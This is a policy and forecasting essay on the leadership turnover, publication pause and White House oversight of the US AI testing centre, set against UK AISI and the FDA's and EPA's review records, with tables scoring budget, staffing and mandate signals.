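Kelly had been integral to drafting the executive order that led to the centre, according to AP's *Biden Administration Names Director Of New AI Safety Institute* (2024). She was not a computer scientist, and the Commerce Department appointed people who knew the subject better to work with her. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, became chief technology officer the same week Kelly was named director, according to ANSI (2024), the American standards organisation. Later that year the department named Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, as head of AI safety. Mara Campbell would run operations on an acting basis and Mark Latonero would lead international work, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary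 Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, and Rob Reich joined as a senior adviser.

Kelly announced her departure on LinkedIn in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). It is unclear who ran the centre day to day for the next 14 months. During that time the centre was renamed and became industry's main point of contact in the US government, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers.

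Accounts differ on who decided to remove Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Fall instead. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The two accounts agree on the timing, since someone four days into a job may well still be onboarding. Who made the decision matters more, because if the White House can remove a director whom the Commerce Department has just hired, the director needs the White House's support to do the job.

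Fall resigned on 20 July, 88 days after Mitchell reported his selection. NDTV noted that the administration did not say why. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had called Fall the centre's next director and mentioned no time limit. If the official was right, the department knew in April that it would soon need another director and didn't tell the public.

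Raman had become director of NIST three weeks earlier and took on the centre in addition to that job. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. On 8 November, 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent director, and no appointment seems to have followed by early December. On the public record, the centre has had a permanent director for about 15 of the 34 months since Kelly's appointment.

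### What a forecaster would have inferred

News of a director's appointment combines evidence about technical expertise, political standing and security of tenure. A director can have any one of these without the others. Technical expertise helps a director recognise a bad test. Political standing gets a director's warnings heard by people who can act on them. Security of tenure lets a director report an unwelcome finding without losing the job.

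Kelly had political standing but little technical background. The centre still signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic within seven months of her appointment and had tested an unreleased model within nine, which is faster than a forecaster who put expertise first would have expected. Her deputies could supply the expertise, and her work on the executive order probably helped her get things done in Washington. However, her standing came from Biden and lost its value when he left office.

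Burns had the most direct experience of frontier models. On the day of the appointment, a forecaster would reasonably have raised their estimate of the probability of competent testing, but this would have been a mistake. Burns's career also made the appointment politically weak, because one of Burns's former employers was in a public fight with the administration. News coverage of that fight was a better predictor than Burns's research record.

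After that, Fall looked like a safe choice because he had run a large science agency in Trump's first term, which gave him both scientific experience and a history with the president's team. The first news was also encouraging. On 5 May, 12 days after Mitchell's report, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fall probably deserves little credit for these, since three companies' lawyers are unlikely to have settled terms in under two weeks. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. By mid-June the centre had stopped publishing its test reports, and a month later Fall was no longer director.

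As head of NIST, Raman has more control over the centre's staff and money than a separate director would, and can move funds to it from other laboratory programmes. But the centre accounts for only about 0.5% of NIST's budget, so Raman has to divide time between it and the rest of the agency's work.

The centre's record also gives a crude estimate of how long the next director will last. Three directors left in 15 months of permanent leadership, or one every five months. If directors continued to leave at that rate, a new one would have about a 9% chance of lasting a year. The figure is too rough to take literally, because it rests on three people, one of whom left after a change of president. It is still a reason to start with an estimate well below the 80% or 90% that would seem natural for the head of an established agency.

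### Who decides what the centre publishes

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, then the White House's national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the pause to worries that criminals or terrorists could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

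The officials expected the centre to keep testing in private, and it evidently did so for at least a few weeks. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in late June, the company announced that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). The new safeguards did not exist when the controls began on 12 June, so the centre must have tested them after the order to stop publishing.

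This episode shows what the public loses when a testing body cannot publish. Anthropic announced the favourable result, and it had the most to gain from doing so. If the researchers had found the safeguards weak, Anthropic would have had little reason to mention it, and the centre had orders not to. The centre's opinion may have been fair, but outsiders had no report to judge it by.

The centre could publish a model's overall scores while leaving out details that would help an attacker. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised its public reports on Chinese models, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's products. A total halt to publication stopped these reports too, although they are very unlikely to have embarrassed an American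 company.

The letter also suggests that Senator Budd, who wanted the centre to publish again, thought the decision lay with the White House rather than the director. Budd addressed it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and sent copies to five other senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the White House chief of staff. Fall, who was still the centre's director, was not among the recipients.

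Later reports suggest that Budd was right. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an article in The Information on 12 October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around the time Fall took over, so he may never have run it alone. Reuters also reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. At IFP's estimated cost per specialist, the centre's $10 million budget pays for fewer than 30 people, so three officials could be a tenth of the staff.

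In November, ABC News published an Associated Press report in which two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, while the centre remained part of the Commerce Department. This looser arrangement may be a version of the October plan or a separate step.

### Whether closeness to the president helps

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could affect decisions on serious matters such as biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests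 undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official gave The Information two reasons: coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

The argument about prominence has some merit. Test results have no effect unless someone with power reads them, and senior officials have powers over developers that the centre lacks, as the export controls in June showed. Reuters also reports that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, although Executive Order 14409 does not mention it. The argument about money is weaker, because the president had already requested $27 million for the centre, and the money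 has to come from Congress, which does not report to him.

There is no public example of officials altering one of the centre's findings. That is only mildly reassuring, because an alteration would be very hard to detect while the centre publishes nothing. An informal reporting line makes the problem worse, since no document sets out who may delay or edit a report. Critics would have much less reason to worry if the centre moved formally to the White House and published its results than if it stayed where it is and kept them secret.

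The centre's political patrons also leave. By June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had moved to an advisory council and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross left in mid-November, about five weeks after the report that the centre's officials would work for him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will fill in until the Senate votes on a successor, according to Matishak's *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (2026). Clayton also coordinates the administration's work on AI, so the centre may end up with a more powerful patron than before, but it will have to build a new relationship within months of starting the last one.

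### Britain's leaders and their staying power

UK AISI has also changed directors often, so turnover alone does not explain the American centre's troubles. The UK institute is on its third director in about three years, and an interim director was in charge when it tested Mythos.

The rest of the leadership was more stable. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor, was still chair three years after his appointment. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer recruited from OpenAI, is now also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The AI Security Institute says that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. If the director leaves, they can all still decide what to test and whether the results are sound.

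The British institute's leaders also outlasted the politicians who appointed them. Hogarth kept his post when Labour replaced the Conservative government that had appointed him, while Kelly left 16 days after the new US president took office. Henry de Zoete, who helped to set up the institute under Rishi Sunak, returned to lead it under a different government. British ministers could dismiss any of the institute's leaders, so their jobs are secure mostly because the parties agree that the institute is useful. That could change, but in Britain this agreement has protected them better than a formal guarantee would have.

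Through Leung's second job, a senior member of the institute's technical team advises the head of government directly, which is close to what supporters of the White House arrangement want for the American centre. The institute still publishes some of its findings, so political access doesn't require withholding them all. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, filled most of its posts while the two most senior technical ones were vacant, so it had neither a well-known scientist nor a permanent head of safety to speak for its testers.

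The British institute's leaders might not have kept their jobs as long in Washington. Britain has no leading AI company in a public dispute with its government, and few British politicians would gain by attacking the institute.

### Recruiting from the companies

Working at a leading laboratory is probably the quickest way to learn the skills a testing body needs. People who have trained frontier models know how a small change in prompting or tools can raise a score, and which parts of a developer's safety report to doubt. Their former colleagues may also help when the testers need a different version of a model. Few people have learned this work anywhere else, so a government that refuses to hire from the companies will have very few candidates.

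Recruits from AI companies may be too lenient with an industry where they have friends, perhaps shares, and a likely next job. A subtler risk is that they will see the subject as their old employers do. They may look hard for the dangers that AI companies like to study, such as help with biological weapons, and pay less attention to ordinary abuses.

Another fear is that recruits will promote the policies of one company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that an adviser in Biden's White House hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and some people called this a conflict of interest. That case did not involve the US centre, and policy staff can agree with a company because they think it is right.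 But Burns's removal shows that such suspicion can end an appointment whether or not it is fair.

The available results show little sign of leniency. Britain's institute, whose leaders include former OpenAI staff, broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In 2024 the US centre, with Christiano as its head of AI safety, published direct criticism of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, these are only the public findings, and a lenient tester would be more likely to omit a problem from a report than to deny it.

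A body can manage conflicts of interest if it has several senior people from different places. It can require them to sell their shares and keep them out of tests of a former employer's models. Britain's mix of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, university and intelligence backgrounds makes this fairly easy. It would be harder for a small centre where one former Anthropic researcher had the final say on every model. It would have been wise to appoint a deputy as well, to decide on Anthropic's models.

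Removing Burns did not solve this problem, and it gave the best candidates for the centre another reason to stay where they are, besides the far lower pay in government. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Burns was removed because of ties to Anthropic. Other researchers could conclude that they might lose a new job at the centre within a week because a past employer had quarrelled with the government.

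### Why tenure told more than background

Across these appointments, the centre's progress was inversely related to its directors' technical backgrounds. It made its clearest progress under Kelly, who had the least technical training, and gained nothing from Burns, who knew frontier models best. Technical expertise still matters for testing, but deputies can provide it, as they did in 2024. Nobody below the director can make up for a lack of political support.

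Tenure was more informative, though insecure tenure did not prevent progress while the president who appointed Kelly was in office. Her position was no more secure than Fall's, yet the centre signed agreements and tested models during her year. Because her tenure was insecure, that progress was a poor basis for forecasts that ran past the election. No director of the US centre has had a secure position, so the centre's history can't show how much secure tenure would help.

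Short tenure may also be a symptom of wider disputes. The dispute with Anthropic ended Burns's appointment, and a struggle over who should control AI testing probably explains both the halt in publishing and some of Fall's difficulties. A forecaster who waited for a resignation would often learn of such a struggle too late. The deletion of the web page in May and the order to stop publishing in June were signs of this struggle, and both came before Fall left.

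A director's likely tenure can matter more than expertise, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert who stays for a year has a 70% chance of producing good published tests, a generalist who stays has a 55% chance, and the chance is 30% if either leaves early. If the expert has political enemies and only a 30% chance of staying, the overall chance of good tests is 42%. With a generalist who has an 80% chance of staying, the overall chance is 50%. The expert would be the better choice if both were equally likely to stay.

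When the Commerce Department names the next director, a forecaster should therefore first check whether the post is permanent, who can overrule the director, and whether anyone at the White House objects to the choice, and then look at the director's research record. The first published evaluation will be a better test than the announcement. NIST planned for the centre to produce four reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 even without extra money, so if none has appeared by the following summer, the new director probably does not control what the centre publishes.

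## Older regulators: what drug and chemical reviewers show about the same signals

Two US regulators have much longer records than the AI testing bodies, and those records show what can follow a new budget or a legal deadline. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviews, and within nine years the typical review of an ordinary new drug took about half as long. In 2016 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) far more work on new chemicals with little extra money, and the EPA has finished most of its reviews late ever since.

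### Faster drug reviews after 1992

Before 1992 the FDA had too few reviewers, and American patients often waited for drugs that Europeans could already buy. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge fees to the companies whose products it reviewed. In return, the FDA agreed to meet speed targets. Under the 1997 renewal, for example, it had to act on 90% of the standard applications filed in fiscal 1998 within 12 months, according to the goals that the National Academies reprinted.

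The law also stopped Congress from using the fees to replace ordinary funding. The FDA could collect them only if it kept spending at least as much of its appropriation on drug reviews as it had in 1992, after inflation. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) gives the results in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | From fees | From appropriations | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0 | 120 | 0% |
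| 1993 | 9 | 127 | 7% |
| 1995 | 74 | 140 | 35% |
| 1997 | 84 | 148 | 36% |
| 1999 | 123 | 160 | 43% |
| 2001 | 161 | 163 | 50% |

The money paid for more staff, and the number of full-time equivalents working on reviews rose from about 1,300 in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001. The median approval time for standard drugs, which offer no major advance over existing ones, fell from 27 months to 14. The FDA's white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2005), counts applications differently and gives a smaller fall, from 22.1 months in 1993 to 13.8 in 2003.

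According to the white paper, the FDA's review staff almost doubled between 1992 and 2004, while applications rose by just over half. That left the agency with about 30% more review staff per application.

It is less clear which part of the law shortened approval times. The Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* considers whether the fees relieved a shortage of reviewers or gave officials and politicians new reasons to hurry. A study in *Health Affairs* by researchers at Michigan and Harvard concluded that the fee programme itself had no effect on approval times, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reported. The study credited the larger staff, regardless of who paid for it. If that is right, a forecaster should give more weight to the number of reviewers than to the source of their salaries. New York's plan to bill AI developers for its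 new office would then matter mainly for how many staff it funds.

Adding staff did not speed up every type of review. From 1998 to 2001, the median approval time for standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient rose from about 13 months to 20, although funding was still growing. Approval times for biological products, such as vaccines, fluctuated with no clear trend. The 1997 renewal had given reviewers new duties, including meetings with companies during drug development, and fee income fell short of the FDA's estimates.

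Congress did not fund pay rises for the FDA's staff between 1994 and 2001, and the agency had to protect its spending on drug reviews to keep the fees. FDA officials told GAO that they had therefore taken money from other activities. Work on food and medical devices received a shrinking share of the budget. A forecaster who looked only at drug reviews would have overestimated how much the whole agency had gained.

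### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

An agency can meet a deadline by working faster or by checking less. GAO looked for evidence of less checking in the share of new drugs later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons. The share was 1.56% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% for those approved from 1997 to 2000. But it barely changed between the eight years before the law (3.10%) and the eight years after it (3.47%).

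The FDA objected, with reason, that the four-year comparison rested on very few withdrawals. The percentages are consistent with two withdrawals among 128 drugs in the first period and seven among 131 in the second. If the risk were the same in both periods, chance alone would put at least seven of the nine withdrawals in the second period about one time in ten. The increase deserves attention, but it could well be due to chance.

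In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the law had bunched approvals into the last weeks before each deadline. They also compared drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved close to a deadline had more safety problems later, as KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In the original paper, their odds of leaving the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

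That interval is very wide. If 2% of the other drugs eventually left the market, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline did too. Across the interval, that share would range from under 3% to 36%.

FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the same journal, and Carpenter and colleagues stood by their main finding. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would pile up near the deadline and cause more problems afterwards even if reviewers never rushed. But reviewers facing a deadline do have an obvious reason to cut their questions short.

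The dispute matters for AI because outsiders will often see whether a testing body met a deadline, but rarely whether it tested well. The FDA's white paper reports that the agency met or exceeded every review target since 1992. That is good evidence of speed, but it doesn't help settle whether Carpenter and colleagues are right.

### Chemical reviews after 2016

Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA unless the agency stepped in. EPA made a formal decision on only about 20% of notices and let the rest go to market. Under the 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA must decide on every notice, normally within the same 90 days, and the company must wait for the decision. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, this increased the agency's workload about fivefold.

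GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) shows how long the main type of review then took:

| Year | Reviews completed | Within 90 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 20 | 0% | 90% |

Across these years EPA finished about 8% of the reviews within 90 days. EPA officials nevertheless told GAO that they had hardly missed a deadline, because companies may agree to suspend the 90-day clock and almost all of them had. By its own count, EPA was late in just 22 cases, which it attributed to data-entry errors. The success rate is therefore 8% or more than 98%, depending on whether suspended time counts, so a forecaster needs to know who stopped the clock and why. A company probably has little choice about agreeing to a suspension if the alternative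 is a refusal.

The results for the best year, 2019, also call for caution. EPA let 82% of the chemicals it reviewed that year go on sale without restrictions, compared with 12% in 2017. It may have received safer chemicals or become more lenient. Either way, a decision without restrictions presumably takes less work. Reviews of new microbes fit the same pattern. The law gives EPA 90 days for these too, and it finished 73% to 97% of them on time in each full year from 2017 to 2021. It allowed nearly all of the microbes without restrictions.

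EPA also had to evaluate ten chemicals already in use, including asbestos. It published the scope of all ten evaluations on time in June 2017, but finished only one evaluation by the extended deadline of June 2020. By early 2023 it had proposed safety rules for one chemical, four months late. Meeting the first deadline was a poor indicator of whether EPA would meet the later ones. Writing a scope is a planning task, much like writing the AI plans that US agencies reliably filed after Stanford's first audit.

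### The staffing gap

EPA blamed its delays mainly on a lack of staff. The office that reviews chemicals had about 300 full-time equivalents in July 2018 and 305 in fiscal 2022, or 82% of the 374 it then estimated it needed. The shortage was much worse among human health assessors, whose work is essential to every review. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had only two and was aiming for about 11. As at the EU AI Office, the overall staffing figure didn't show the shortages in the most important posts.

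Hiring did little to close the gap. According to GAO, the office hired 26 people and lost 23 in the year to September 2022, so its staff grew by about 1%, from 259 to 262 (this is a headcount, which is why it differs from the figure of 305). Counting only the hires would have suggested growth of 10%. New staff also needed long training alongside senior colleagues before they could review a chemical alone, which may have slowed the experienced reviewers in the short run.

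Congress had given the office authority to hire up to 25 scientists outside the normal civil service rules, starting in fiscal 2022. The office hired nobody under that authority that year because it was still completing the paperwork. A similar exception helped Britain's institute grow, but forecasters should wait for the first appointment before giving such authority much weight.

The budget requests were the earliest warning sign. EPA's requests for this work stayed roughly level from fiscal 2016 to 2022, although its duties had multiplied. Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process* reports that the agency later complained that the previous administration had never asked Congress for more. The request jumped only in fiscal 2023, from $75.5 million to $124.2 million. Congress may not grant an increase that a president requests,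 but if a president requests none for an agency with five times the work, the forecast for that agency's capacity should fall sharply.

Fees did not make up EPA's funding shortfall. The 2016 law let EPA recover up to a quarter of its costs from industry, but the first fee rule brought in only about 13% of a cost estimate that EPA considered artificially low. At the FDA, by contrast, fees were paying for half of all drug reviews within nine years.

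GAO blamed poor planning more than EPA did. The office had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping staff, and its assessment of missing skills was out of date. EPA replied that GAO had overstated the planning problem and that money mattered more. Both could be right, since an agency can't hire without funds and is likely to spend new funds badly if it doesn't know which skills it lacks.

### What has happened since

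The office adopted a workforce plan in February 2024 and meant to achieve all the plan's goals by that September. By February 2026 it had paused the plan, after an internal reorganisation and new executive orders on staffing, according to GAO. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) made two further recommendations on planning and measuring performance, and both were still open thirteen months later. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed for that report complained of delays.

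EPA's output recovered for a while. It completed or closed 145 notices in fiscal 2023 and 216 in 2024, when 192 new ones arrived. That reduced the queue by about 24, but 427 notices were still waiting on 1 April 2025. If the queue kept shrinking at that rate, EPA would need about 18 years to clear it. Output then fell again. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that uses a narrower count, reports 165 completed cases in fiscal 2024 and 135 in 2025.

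In spring 2025 EPA found 79 applications waiting for the exemption that covers chemicals made in small amounts, set up a dedicated team, and assessed all of them in two months, but the main queue hardly moved. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, of which 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. The council represents manufacturers and wants faster decisions, but its figures are close to EPA's own.

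Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the whole backlog, apparently including exemptions, at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January. EPA's inspector general still listed staffing as a problem for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*. EPA's power to charge TSCA fees was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and Congress extended it only to 11 December, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The US centre's stopgap funding runs out on the same day.

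In the scoring table, the 1992 law counts as a correct signal of timely reviews and the 2016 law as a false positive. The most useful difference between them for a forecaster is the change in staff per case, which outsiders could estimate within a year or two of each law. The same check applies to the EU AI Office, which plans to hire more staff but is also taking on new duties.

One weakness of this explanation is that the two agencies had different tasks. Before 1992, the FDA already had to approve every new drug, so Congress asked it to do a familiar job faster. EPA had to invent procedures while using them, which its officials compared to building an aeroplane in flight. Even with twice the staff, EPA would probably have missed many deadlines in the first few years. Unfamiliar work is a less plausible explanation for a backlog ten years later.

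### Studies that cover more agencies

Two agencies can't show what usually happens, but political scientists have tested some of the same signals on larger samples.

On budgets, the classic work is *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* by Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966). They studied 56 US domestic agencies from 1947 to 1963 and found that two simple rules described most of their budgets well:

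request = a × last year's appropriation + error

appropriation = b × this year's request + error

Here *a* and *b* are percentages that stay fairly stable for each agency, though they tended to shift when a new administration took office. On this evidence, requests predict appropriations very well, which seems to contradict the finding that they predict NIST's appropriations poorly.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Suppose an agency always asks for 5% more than it got last year and Congress always grants 95% of the request. Each appropriation is then 99.75% of the previous one, so a forecaster who ignored the request and repeated last year's figure would be off by only about 0.25%. When budgets change this little, a good fit can't show whether the request adds any information beyond last year's figure.

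The US centre's request for fiscal 2027 is a much harder case because it is 2.7 times the previous appropriation. The second rule, with *b* at 95%, predicts an appropriation of almost $26 million, while repeating the previous one gives $10 million. The rules came from established agencies where changes were gradual, so they only weakly support the higher figure.

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, David Lewis (2007) compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants, using scores that the White House budget office gave to about 600 programmes under President George W. Bush. After he allowed for other differences between the programmes, those run by appointees scored roughly five or six points lower on a 100-point scale.

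Appointees had more education and more private management experience on average, but neither was associated with better scores. Career managers' longer tenure and earlier experience inside the bureau explained why their programmes scored higher. In the history of the US centre, a director's likely tenure was also more informative than an impressive career. The effect is modest, however, and the scores measured programme management rather than technical skill. The managers in Lewis's study were also not assigned to programmes at random, so presidents may have sent appointees to the more troublesome ones.

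Vacant posts seem to do harm too. Piper and Lewis (2023), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, found that persistent vacancies in agency leadership were generally associated with worse performance. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because good candidates avoid agencies in trouble. For forecasting, a long vacancy is a bad sign whether it causes the trouble or results from it, but filling the post will help only if the vacancy is a cause.

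*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) examined about two decades of records from the federal government's regular list of planned rules. Rules with a deadline set by law moved only modestly faster than others. Agencies were also more likely to issue them without first asking the public for comments, which saves time but sacrifices some quality. The EPA case fits the first finding, and the dispute over drug safety resembles the second.

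Congress doesn't set deadlines at random either. It may set them for subjects it cares about, which agencies would have hurried anyway, and this would make deadlines look more effective than they are. Or it may set them where it expects delay, which would make them look less effective than they are. A forecaster can reasonably expect a deadline alone to speed up an agency's work slightly, and a deadline that comes with staff to speed it up more.

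### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The biggest difference is that the FDA and EPA can keep a product off the market. A company that needs approval loses money every month it waits, so it has a reason to pay fees and lobby for more reviewers. Drug companies accepted the 1992 fees for this reason, and the American Chemistry Council now campaigns for a better-funded EPA programme. An AI developer that can release a model without the US centre's approval has much less reason to care whether the centre is understaffed.

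This also means that outsiders can count the queue when EPA has too few reviewers, but they see no backlog when UK AISI or the US centre has too few testers, because companies release their models anyway. The closest match to these AI testing bodies is EPA before 2016, when most chemicals went to market without a decision, so a forecaster who looked only for missed deadlines would have thought the agency was coping well.

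Drug and chemical reviewers also have settled methods. The FDA can ask for clinical trials of a known type, and two competent reviewers will mostly agree on what makes a good one. When methods are settled, the number of reviewers is a fair guide to how much an agency can do. AI testers are still working out how to measure some of the abilities they worry about, so doubling their number might not double what they find. A few exceptional people probably matter more in AI testing than they did among the FDA's 2,300.

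Speed is the other problem. Even after improving, the FDA took 14 months to review a typical standard drug, and a leading AI company may release several models in that time. The FDA's staff grew by about 125 people a year for eight years, and drugs still needed much the same kind of review at the end of that period as at the start. An AI testing body that took eight years to build its staff would end up hiring for outdated tests.

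Because of these differences, the FDA's success is weaker evidence about an AI regulator than EPA's difficulties are. The FDA's success depended on steady growth and settled methods, which an AI body may not have. EPA struggled even though it could block products and companies had to submit their chemicals to it. An AI body that receives new duties without new staff has neither advantage, so a forecaster should expect it to do no better than EPA.

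## The signals compared, with a worked forecast

No signal in these cases is equally relevant to access, testing and action. The table shows how each of the six performed. "Cost of faking" means how much a government with no plan to build capacity would have to spend or give up to produce the signal. An asterisk marks an entry that is based on a single body.

| Signal | Typical lead time | False alarms | Missed rises | Cost of faking | Bears on |
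|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 7 to 10 months from new money to testing* | requests and a bill for the US centre* | EU AI Office, which grew with little new money* | low for a request, high for an appropriation | testing |
| Recruitment | 16 to 25 months from announced posts to filled ones* | Biden's AI recruits; early reports of an EU head of safety | none | low for an advertisement, high for people in post | testing |
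| Mandate with a deadline | 2 years from law to powers, then 3 weeks to first use* | 18 of 27 EU governments; EPA after 2016 | Britain; US centre in 2024 | low for an order, high for a statute | access, action |
| Testing agreement | 2 to 8 months to a named model | most of the Bletchley companies* | none | low until someone names a model | access |
| Computing power | none, since testing began 17 months before the machines fully opened* | first Edinburgh plan* | US centre's tests in 2024* | low for a promise, high for a working machine | testing |
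| Leader's background | no consistent lead* | Burns and Fall* | Kelly* | high for the career, low for the appointment | testing |

President Biden's fiscal 2025 request, included in the budget row, makes the current request look less promising. He asked for $50 million for the centre, and Congress provided $10 million. The $50 million figure comes from the background to Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase …?*, a question about fiscal 2026 on a site where people bet play money on future events.

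A mandate can also have several lead times. Under the EU's AI Act, developers' duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Counting from the Act's entry into force, a forecaster should therefore have allowed two years for the first formal request for information, and should allow three for enforcement against every model.

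### Rough ratios from very few cases

Six episodes are clear enough to count. Capacity grew at UK AISI, the EU AI Office, the US centre in 2024 and the FDA after 1992. It did not visibly grow at EPA after 2016 or at the US centre in 2025 and 2026. For testing agreements, the cases are six American developers, and the outcome is whether a named model reached government testers before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had both an agreement and such a model. Microsoft and xAI had only an agreement, and Meta had neither.

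| Signal | Correct signals | False alarms | Missed rises | Correct silences | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New money provided | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Law setting out duties | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement with a particular company | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

A single case can change these ratios a lot. New money has a perfect ratio of 0 only because the count excludes the US centre's modernisation loan. Counting the loan as new money that brought no growth raises the ratio to 0.67. For agreements, a single named test of a Microsoft or xAI model would lower the ratio to 0.5. Two of the three companies without a named test had agreements, but with so few companies, a 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 9% to 99%.

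The ratio of 1 for laws is probably the most misleading. It measures whether a law predicts growth in testing, which both Britain and the United States achieved without one. Laws would score better as a predictor of legal power to act, but only the EU AI Office has both gained such power over frontier models and begun to use it.

There are too few independent cases to calculate a ratio for computing power or leaders' backgrounds. All 27 EU governments had the same deadline to name national AI authorities, so the deadline could not help a forecaster distinguish the nine that met the requirement by June 2026 from the rest.

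### Combinations that are worth waiting for

Two signals are most useful together when the second confirms that the step following the first has succeeded. In the invented six-step chain from a promise of money to a corrected model, an appropriation confirms only the vote, which raises the chance that the whole chain will succeed from 26% to 33%. If the posts have also been filled, three steps are confirmed and the chance rises to 51%.

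Each of those two signals has failed on its own. NIST's AI programme committed only three-quarters of its 2025 appropriation that year, and most of the AI specialists the Biden administration hired were gone within months of the change of president. Once people are in post, the old appropriation adds little to a forecast. The next one matters more because it determines whether the agency can keep them.

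An agreement with a dated test works the same way. Developers' safety documents offer an easy check on whether a testing body is finding flaws. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by the US centre. The companies choose what to credit, and the centre may have reported problems privately. Still, a body that tests most major models and finds real flaws should be credited in some of these documents.

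A permanent director is more informative if the centre also publishes evaluations. The White House's June 2026 pause on publishing had at least one exception. A letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites a July assessment in which the centre and UK AISI found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A forecaster should therefore check which subjects and whose models the reports cover, as well as how many reports there are.

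### Signals with a common cause

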